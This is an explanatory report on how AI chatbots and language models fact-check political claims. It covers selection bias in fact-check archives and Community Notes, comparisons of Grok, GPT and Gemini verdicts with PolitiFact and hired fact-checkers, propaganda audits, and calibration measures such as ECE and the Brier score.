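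The existing evidence makes it likely that some of the partisan gap is real, at least in the Trump years, but none of it measures how much the selection of claims adds to the gap.

### What people ask Grok to check

Requests to AI systems give a different picture of which claims get checked, because users choose them. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied a 10% random sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true". The sample included 47,899 requests. After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 questioned posts remained.

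Wack and Warren used the AI model Claude to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. For posts about politics and government, the share was 52.0%. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of all the posts it answered.

These verdicts are Grok's, so some will be wrong. When Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity, it agreed with 84% of Grok's true verdicts and 80% of its false ones, excluding claims Perplexity couldn't resolve. The two systems may make some of the same errors. But even large errors would not change the basic finding. If Grok had wrongly confirmed 30% of the false posts and never rejected a true one, about 31% of the posts would still be true.

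That is still far above the share in professional archives. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of the verdicts in FACTors, the dataset covering 39 fact-checking organisations, are "true". Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch is an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts true. It answers readers' questions with a yes or no, which suggests that true verdicts are rare elsewhere largely because of how organisations choose claims.

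The requests aren't a random sample of political speech either. They come from one platform over two months, and about a quarter looked rhetorical or contained no real question. Leaving those out raised the share rated true slightly, to 53.2%. For a developer, though, the sample's main advantage is that it shows what people ask an AI system to judge.

### Why Community Notes never confirms a post

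Wack and Warren also looked up the same 29,294 posts in the Community Notes data. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of them, but only 3.3% had a note on display. Among posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a note on display, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. Displayed notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first request to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute.

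X displays a note only if the note classifies the post as potentially misleading and raters find it helpful. Wack and Warren confirmed this in the program that scores the notes. The program has two rules for promoting a note to display, and both skip notes that classify a post as not misleading. Its rules for rejecting notes apply to both kinds.

Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes that criticised a post (61% of ratings against 50%). These ratings don't show how many confirming notes would have qualified for display, since X also requires agreement between people who usually disagree. X stopped giving confirming notes a status in 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them but still doesn't let them reach "helpful" status,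 although it plans to, according to its documentation.

Of 171 notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true, 57% contradicted Grok by saying that the central claim was false. Another 37% objected to the framing, added context, corrected a detail or said that the claim had become outdated. Those notes and Grok may both have been right, because they addressed different questions.

The missing confirmations could matter to readers. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

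### How a lopsided archive affects AI systems

If 92% of the claims in a test set are not true, a system that never answers "true" will score 92%. A real system can benefit from the same imbalance if it is merely too suspicious. Suppose one system recognises 98% of false claims but only half of true ones, while a balanced system gets 88% of each right:

| System | False claims right | True claims right | Score on an archive with 8% true claims | Score on requests with 50% true claims |
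|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | 94% | 74% |
| Balanced | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The suspicious system wins on the archive but loses badly on the users' requests. Its "false" verdicts are also less reliable on the requests, where 66% are correct, compared with 96% on the archive.

A test set made from displayed Community Notes is even more lopsided, because it contains no confirmed posts. A system that called every post misleading would score 100%. Renault and his colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity with displayed notes, so their comparison can't show how often the bots would reject a post that contributors had confirmed.

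A system trained on an archive may also overestimate how often claims are false. Suppose it finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. If half of all claims are true, the claim has a 75% chance of being true. If the system has learned from the archive that only 8% are true, it will put the chance at about 21% and probably answer "false".

The system could also learn to judge one party's statements more harshly. In the example with two equally truthful parties, doing this to Party A would improve the system's score on the archive but be unfair to Party A in practice. Removing speakers' names may not prevent this, because the topic and wording often reveal the party.

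Fact-checkers also focus on famous politicians. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may therefore do poorly on claims by less prominent members of Congress, if those members make different kinds of claims. A good score on statements by Trump and Sanders is weak evidence that a system would accurately judge a state legislator's claim about a local water bill.

### Better test sets and better reporting

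The simplest remedy is to report accuracy on true and false claims separately. Anyone can then estimate how often the system would be right on a different mix of claims:

accuracy = (share of true claims × accuracy on true claims) + (share of false claims × accuracy on false claims)

The test set also needs enough true claims to measure accuracy on them precisely. A sample of 1,000 claims from the archive would contain only about 80 true ones, so a measured accuracy of 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

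Researchers can also reweight the claims, counting each one more heavily the less likely fact-checkers were to choose it. In the two-party example, each true statement in the archive stands for 20 true statements in speech. Each false statement stands for two if Party A made it and four if Party B did. These weights recover the correct figure of 20% false for both parties. But researchers have to know the selection rates, which are what people dispute. Someone who assumed that fact-checkers had checked half of each party's false statements would conclude that only 11% of Party B's statements were false.

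Reweighting also can't supply kinds of claims that the archive lacks. The archive's true claims are mostly ones that sounded wrong to somebody, so they may be harder to judge than ordinary true statements. VERITAS uses AI models to rewrite false claims as accurate ones. Adding these helps balance the numbers of true and false claims, but they may not resemble the true statements that people doubt.

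Random sampling deals with both problems if researchers sample from the right population. Comparing politicians requires statements drawn at random from speeches, ads and posts. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers also check randomly chosen members of Congress, with each state and level of seniority represented. Testing a chatbot requires a random sample of users' requests and experts who judge every claim in it, including those that look true.

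Fact-checkers could also publish more confirmations. Wack and Warren suggest that newsrooms consider checking claims that users doubt, and that platforms test displaying confirming notes that meet the same standards as critical ones. They add that such tests should check whether a confirmation makes readers more confident in a post that is accurate but misleading in context.

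## How closely AI verdicts match those of fact-checkers

The best comparison so far suggests that an AI system can agree with a professional fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would. The model Grok-3 agreed with hired fact-checkers on 57.9% of its verdicts about posts on X, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In other tests, AI verdicts have ranged from near-random to near-perfect. The results depend heavily on how many verdicts a system can choose from and whether it can find a published fact-check of the same claim.

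### The steps of an AI fact-check

A chatbot with web access reads the claim, searches for evidence, selects sources, weighs them and writes a verdict. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) includes two early examples. In one, a model checked Donald Trump's statement that Ted Cruz was mathematically out of the race for the 2016 Republican nomination. It searched Google for the delegate count on the right date and concluded that the statement was mostly true. In the other, it checked whether Trump's driver "did burnouts" at a racetrack. It reported that it had found accounts of a lap in the presidential limousine but nothing about burnouts.

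Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news between 9 and 22 February 2026. Many got more than 90% right, but they did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Someone who has just read a false claim may well ask a question like this, such as why a senator cast a vote that never took place.

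A model may also judge the speaker along with the claim. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested how seven commercial models responded to a note that the person posting the claim had two earlier posts rated False. All seven responded on the study's main measure, but the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed.

Web search helps only if the system finds useful sources. According to *WildSEEK* (2026), it did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources and Gemini 3.1 the smallest. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often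 on sensitive topics.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta AI failed at the weighing step. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The claim came from a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian websites had spread. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so the written verdict would have misled anyone who stopped reading earlier.

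Written verdicts often make it hard to retrace the earlier steps. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Even when an answer cites sources, they may not support its claims. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found this problem with about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

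### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's six grades

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings. The researchers collected 24,611 claims that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and October 2024, and randomly chose half from each year. Standard models rated these roughly 12,300 claims. Models with built-in reasoning or web search rated about 6,100 of them because these models cost more to run. Each model saw the claim and who made it, then chose one of the six Truth-O-Meter grades or "Not Enough Information".

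The models date from late 2024 and early 2025 and include OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. All are now well behind the best public models.

The main score is called macro F1. For a single grade, such as Half True, precision is the share of the model's Half True verdicts that PolitiFact also rated Half True. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's Half True claims to which the model gave that grade. F1 combines the two:

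F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. A perfect match scores 1. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the six grades were equally common.

Without search or other help, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Reasoning made little difference. It added 0.06 on average where it helped, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash.

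The effect of web search depended on the company. Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, from about 0.27 to about 0.77, and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and they almost never cited a web page. DeVerna and colleagues describe the overall gains from search as moderate, which is fair as an average of these results.

The scores are low partly because the test uses six grades. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to sort them into true and false. On the six-grade scale, it matched PolitiFact's grade on just 10% of the True claims and 47% of the Mostly True ones. No human fact-checker took the new test, but in Lim's study the Washington Post matched PolitiFact's grade on only 64% of the statements.

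### A database that contains the answers

The largest gain came from a database of fact-checks. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise PolitiFact's articles, stored 24,451 of the summaries, and gave each model the three, six or nine most similar to the claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o's score reached 0.90. Stanford's own account, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, describes this as a dramatic gain from high-quality evidence.

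But the database included PolitiFact's article about each claim the models had to judge, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the models received six summaries, the one about the claim was among them 98% of the time. A program that picked out that summary and copied its verdict would have matched PolitiFact on nearly every claim without judging any evidence, and GPT-4o matched PolitiFact slightly less often than that.

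The experiment therefore shows that models can find a given claim in a list of similar ones and report what a fact-checker concluded about it. This is useful because politicians repeat claims and false posts can circulate for years. A newsroom could use such a system to answer readers' questions about claims it has already checked.

This is very weak evidence about claims that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is not their reasoning but "whether they have access to the right information in the first place". Their data can't establish this, because the information given to the models already included the verdict.

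The web search results have a similar problem. GPT-4o Search linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its fact-checks, and GPT-4o mini Search did so in 44%. Some of the gain from search must have come from finding PolitiFact's own verdict. This may also be why search helped a lot here but little in *WildSEEK*, which tested more general requests for information.

How well such a system would work for the public depends on what people ask. Suppose it matches a fact-checker's grade on 90% of the claims in its database and 30% of all others. It will then match on 60% of users' questions if half of them are about claims in the database, but on only 36% if a tenth are.

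A better test would build the database only from articles published before a certain date, then use it to judge claims that PolitiFact checked after that date. The researchers would have to remove new claims that repeat old ones, and ideally also the verdicts at the end of the summaries. If the database still improved the scores, that would be good evidence that earlier reporting helps a model judge a new claim. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news and recommend doing so.

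### Grok and Perplexity on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied posts that users had asked AI bots to check. Their February 2026 version reports 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

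People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of people who asked Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. As with PolitiFact's archive, the gap in ratings could come from differences in the posts themselves, from users' choice of what to question, or from the bots' judgments.

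Grok's answers may have less influence than the number of requests suggests. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 posts that called on Grok, and according to Wack and Warren's summary of that work, its answers often reached only small audiences. But AI fact-checks can change the minds of people who see them. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which bot had written a fact-check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

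When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false. The remaining third were milder disagreements, for instance when only one bot gave a mixed verdict. Wack and Warren's figures of 80% or more are higher partly because they exclude Grok's mixed verdicts, which removes most of the mild disagreements.

Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts, and the results changed as the study grew. The fifth and newest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren report its main figures.

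| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Agreement among fact-checkers | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the February version, Perplexity's agreement with the fact-checkers was 57.7%, and both Perplexity and Grok agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. By September, this gap had shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4 for Grok. More than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers, and the rest came from higher agreement between them and Grok.

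The larger sample may account for much of the difference. With 100 posts, the 64% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and with 188 posts the margin is still about seven. The February and September figures may also describe different systems. In February, versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through a developer interface matched fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as the fact-checkers matched one another. The September figure is for the model Grok-3, so it may not describe the replies that users saw on X.

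The September result is still the most useful available for comparing an AI system with individual fact-checkers. It is also better than it looks, because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another, so no system could have scored 100%. Suppose all three fact-checkers rated every post and never gave three different verdicts. Since an average pair agreed 59.3% of the time, all three must have agreed on about 39% of the posts and split two to one on the other 61%. A system that always sided with the majority would then match an individual fact-checker in 0.39 + 0.61 × 2/3, or about 80%, of comparisons. If the fact-checkers sometimes gave three different verdicts, the maximum would be slightly lower.

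### Before anyone has published a fact-check

From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checker Full Fact asked AI models neutrally worded questions about claims they were checking, then repeated the questions once their articles were online. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through developer interfaces. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months, but Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

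Of the 33 errors that Full Fact lists from before publication, 27 concern whether a picture or video was real, or what it showed. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window. Grok and ChatGPT mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv. Very few errors concern a politician's statements, although Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. OpenAI objected that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, which could explain some of the mistakes.

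After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer. Other corrected answers cited the articles. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still labelled a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok's output no longer included a quotation wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but it then included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

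Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company tried them again. Newer models may well do better, but Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then Gemini could find Full Fact's answers online.

Studies of Grok in wartime also found mixed results. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 conflict and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, but in other cases it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

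If chatbots depend on fact-checking articles, they could become less accurate as fact-checking organisations close. Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in training data may greatly improve models' answers.

### Propaganda and partisan news sites

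In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. For each story, they asked a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

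On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct, so the other quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories.

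The experiment used only false stories, so its results can't show how often the chatbots reject true claims. Results based on displayed Community Notes have the same limitation, as does NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January.

NewsGuard's analysts published another audit in Politico on 25 September 2026, about websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers to election questions cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%. If each of the seven chatbots gave 24 answers, those percentages correspond to 17 and 7 answers, so the ranking is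 uncertain.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard said the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which may explain the gap. The questions were designed around 12 of these sites, so the sites probably appear less often in answers to ordinary election questions. Partisan sites can report facts correctly, and the audit did not measure how often the answers were wrong. But readers who don't know who owns a site can't easily judge how much to trust it.

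DeVerna and colleagues also found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited left-leaning sources, judging by which party's supporters had shared each site on Twitter. Nearly 99% of the sources were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, according to Stanford, so a source can be reliable and still have a one-sided audience. Studies that count partisanship and unreliability together produce high totals. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the midterms is materially flawed, counting partisan lean and state-controlled sources as well as factual errors.

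### Newer models, and how often they agree

No published test appears to have compared the strongest models of late 2026 with professional fact-checkers on political claims. The October 2026 test in *From Leniency to Suspicion* gives some idea of how well recent models judge claims that are simply true or false. The models judged 800 claims, in both original and redacted form. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones.

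Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average, 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini (0.62) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.63) had the lowest, and labelled 68% to 70% of the true claims false. Their averages imply that they recognised more than 90% of the false claims, so they would look very accurate on a typical fact-checking archive. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini with little reasoning, so the scores may understate what these models can do.

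Recent models do much better at some other kinds of fact-checking. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to check scientific claims. It scored 96.2 out of 100 on a competition's development set, partly by exploiting the way the claims came in pairs. Most of its few errors came from limits of the benchmark. Verdicts on politicians' forecasts and exaggerations are harder to score as clearly right or wrong.

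AI models may reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B reasoned about scientific claims. After correcting for chance, each pair of models agreed only moderately on the fallacy behind a claim (kappa between 0.43 and 0.51). In a small check on ten recent false claims, all three models rejected most of them, but the share of their reasoning that matched human fact-checkers' ranged from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 11.8% for Qwen3-32B.

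The most detailed figures on disagreement over verdicts come from Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform and has an interest in showing that a single chatbot isn't enough. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Lenz gave 1,000 claims that users had submitted since May 2026 to five models with web search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Fable 5 returned no valid answer for 145 claims, so Lenz used Claude Opus 4.8 for those.

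The five models gave differing verdicts on 63% of the 997 claims that all of them judged. Five raters have more chances to disagree than two, and the average pair of models gave the same verdict on about 63% of claims. That is close to the 63% to 70% agreement in the studies of human fact-checkers, but the claims and rating scales differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Different thresholds seem to explain part of the disagreement. Gemini rated 60% of the claims True and 7% Mostly True, while Sonar rated 32% True and 28% Mostly True. The combined totals are much closer, at 67% and 60%. But at least two models were two or more grades apart on 23% of all claims and 25% of political ones. On 34 claims, one model answered True and another False.

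### Claims that divide fact-checkers

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI systems do worse on political claims that divide professional fact-checkers, but there are reasons to expect it. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* data, all five models agreed 54% of the time when most of them chose True, but only 5% of the time when most chose Mostly True. Lim and Markowitz found that human fact-checkers also disagree most in the middle of the scale. But Lenz collected no human verdicts, so the claims that divided its models may not be the ones that would divide people.

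Three fact-checkers rated Renault and colleagues' 188 posts, so the posts could be used to test directly how well Grok judges claims when fact-checkers disagree. But simply comparing Grok's agreement rates on unanimous and divided posts would be misleading. When fact-checkers split two to one, a system can match at most two of them, so its agreement rate will fall even if it makes no more mistakes than usual.

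A fourth fact-checker would be a better comparison because they would face the same limit. If Grok sided with the majority less often than the fourth fact-checker did, the divided posts would be harder for it than for a professional. At most about 115 of the 188 posts could be two-to-one splits. With that many, Grok's rate of siding with the majority would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the test could reveal a large gap but might miss a small one.

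## What a calibrated verdict says when experts are split

When fact-checkers are split, an AI system's verdict could be more informative if it included a confidence level. But "60% sure this is false" can mean that the claim has a 60% chance of being false, or that 60% of qualified fact-checkers would call it false. A system can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Calibration and the Brier score

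A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

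Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, or 80%. It is 70% confident in the other 40 and gets 28 right, or 70%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Good calibration is not enough, though. If half of all claims are true, a system that gives every claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score also rewards a system for telling true claims from false ones:

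Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The Brier score for a claim is (p − o)², where p is the probability the system gives that the claim is true, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes the Brier score as a strictly proper scoring rule, so a system gets its best expected score only by reporting its real estimate. If the true chance that the claim is true is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The system can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if p equals q.

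A program can have a respectable Brier score and still be poorly calibrated over part of the probability range. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested Jev, a program that estimates how likely it is that documents support a claim. Jev's Brier score was 0.153, well below the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50% (lower is better). But of the claims Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were.

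### Ten fact-checkers and three grades

When there are several grades, the system gives each one a probability, and the Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps. This version runs from 0 to 2, so its values aren't comparable with Jev's.

Suppose ten fact-checkers judge a claim. Six rate it Mostly False, three Half True and one Mostly True. One AI system gives Mostly False a probability of 100%, and another gives the three ratings 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows how each system scores against the rating of a fact-checker drawn at random from the ten.

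| The fact-checker says | Chance | Score if certain of Mostly False | Score for 60%, 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly False | 60% | 0 | 0.26 |
| Half True | 30% | 2 | 0.86 |
| Mostly True | 10% | 2 | 1.26 |
| **Expected score** | | **0.80** | **0.54** |

The second system does better because it reports the disagreement. But if a benchmark keeps only the majority grade as its reference verdict, the first system gets a perfect 0 and the second gets 0.26, so the ranking reverses.

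In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They scored an imaginary perfect system that reported the exact share of people who chose each answer. Its top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75%. Its ECE was therefore 0.25, worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14.

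Baan and colleagues propose comparing the system's probabilities with the verdict distribution, meaning the share of people who give each answer. One of their measures adds up the absolute differences between the probability and the share for each answer, then halves the total. In the example of ten fact-checkers, the system that is certain of Mostly False is off by (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4, and the other system is off by 0. When they adjusted the ordinary model's confidence with a standard correction, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

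A system can also get closer to the human distribution without learning which items divide people. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on cyberbullying severity, a small adjustment to a model's probabilities reduced one measure of distance from 0.294 to 0.144. A similar adjustment that used only the majority labels reached 0.164, so most of the gain required no data on how annotators had split. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021) found that smoothing a model's predictions cut the distance by almost half but did not teach the model the human distributions. A developer should therefore check whether a fact-checking system predicts more disagreement on the claims that divide people.

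Measuring the distribution well takes many fact-checkers. If six in a random sample of ten say Mostly False, the margin of error on the 60% is about 30 percentage points. With 100 fact-checkers it would still be about 10. A larger sample won't remove careless mistakes, and *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls it an important challenge to tell these apart from real disagreement.

### A split over the grade can leave the facts certain

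Even a perfect forecast of the ten verdicts would not be calibrated to the truth. Suppose all ten fact-checkers agree on every fact and would place the claim at 45 on a scale of accuracy from 0 to 100. Six require at least 50 for Half True, so they rate the claim Mostly False. Three require only 40 and rate it Half True, and one very lenient fact-checker gives Mostly True from 45. The split comes entirely from their different thresholds. A system that told users there was a 60% chance that the claim was mostly false would be expressing doubt about the claim's accuracy, which none of the ten fact-checkers has.

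Conversely, all ten might call a claim False because they relied on the same outdated statistic. A perfect forecast of their verdicts would then be wrong about the claim.

The Ohio healthcare ad shows how the two numbers differ. Suppose, for illustration, that every figure in KFF's range of 350,000 to 580,000 is equally likely. The chance that at least 490,000 Ohioans lose their insurance is then 90,000 / 230,000, or 39%. This is the probability that the ad is true under one precise reading. It doesn't measure how fact-checkers would divide over the grade.

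The first number helps a reader who wants to know what will happen, and the second shows how much the grade depends on who assigned it. A system that gives a percentage without specifying which of the two it is will mislead some users.

### Four things to state separately

A verdict can avoid this confusion by stating separately what the evidence establishes, what remains uncertain, which reading the system used, and what a stricter or more lenient fact-checker might conclude. Two claims from earlier sections could look like this:

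| | Congress's 21% pay raise | The Ohio healthcare ad |
|---|---|---|
| **Established** | Members' salaries did not change, and House office budgets rose 21% | Husted voted for the law, and KFF estimated that 350,000 to 580,000 Ohioans could lose insurance |
| **Uncertain** | Almost nothing | How many people will actually lose it |
| **Reading used** | "Pay raise" means a higher salary for members | The number is a forecast, and voting for the law counts as voting for its effects |
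| **Likely grades** | False, or Mostly False from someone who gives credit for the budget increase | Half True, or Mostly True from someone less bothered by the missing word "projected" |

Both claims could split fact-checkers between two neighbouring grades, but only the second involves much uncertainty about the facts, and a single confidence score would not show that difference.

A chatbot doesn't need to give all four parts every time. For the pay raise, two sentences are enough: "No, members' salaries did not change. The 21% increase was for House office budgets." The likely grades matter mainly when the user asks for a grade or when a platform will act on it.

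### How confident AI fact-checkers are

The five models tested in *Beyond Benchmarks* rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10. The ratings were 9 or 10 for 76% of all answers and 74% of answers on political claims. Yet the models' verdicts differed on 63% of the claims.

This disagreement limits how accurate the models can have been. If each claim has exactly one correct grade, Lenz's counts imply that at most about 77% of the answers were correct, which would require the most popular grade to be right every time. The models' average confidence was about 9 out of 10. If a 9 means 90%, they were overconfident by at least 13 percentage points. That estimate is rough, because the prompt didn't define the scale as a percentage and many of the disagreements were only one grade wide.

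The models were less confident in verdicts that fell between True and False. They rated their confidence 9 or 10 for 92% of their True verdicts and 84% of their False ones, but for only about half of those in between. The models also differed from one another in how they used the confidence scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 10 for 69% of claims, while Claude Fable 5 chose it for 18%.

One model's confident answer is a poor guide to whether a claim is contested, but the confidence of several models together is more informative. When all five models rated their confidence at 9 or 10, their verdicts were two or more grades apart on 3% of claims. When at least one rated its confidence at 6 or lower, they were that far apart on 54%. We can't tell from Lenz's data whether the confident answers were right.

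Research on other tasks also suggests caution about models' stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in a preregistered study that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to work out an author's age. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

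Some newer models are underconfident and others are overconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to identify who wrote texts. Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, with an average confidence of 43%.

Good results on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. GLM-5.1 scored 84% on one standard set of medical questions but only 54% on specialist ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41% on the specialist questions, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones. Disputed political claims are hard for different reasons, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model calibrated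 on plain falsehoods will also be calibrated on disputed claims.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning. On three fact-checking datasets, this measure was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested five older models on biographies. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence was 0.09 to 0.23 for individual claims but 0.28 to 0.48 for whole sentences. The higher error for sentences is a good reason to split a compound claim and give each part its own confidence.

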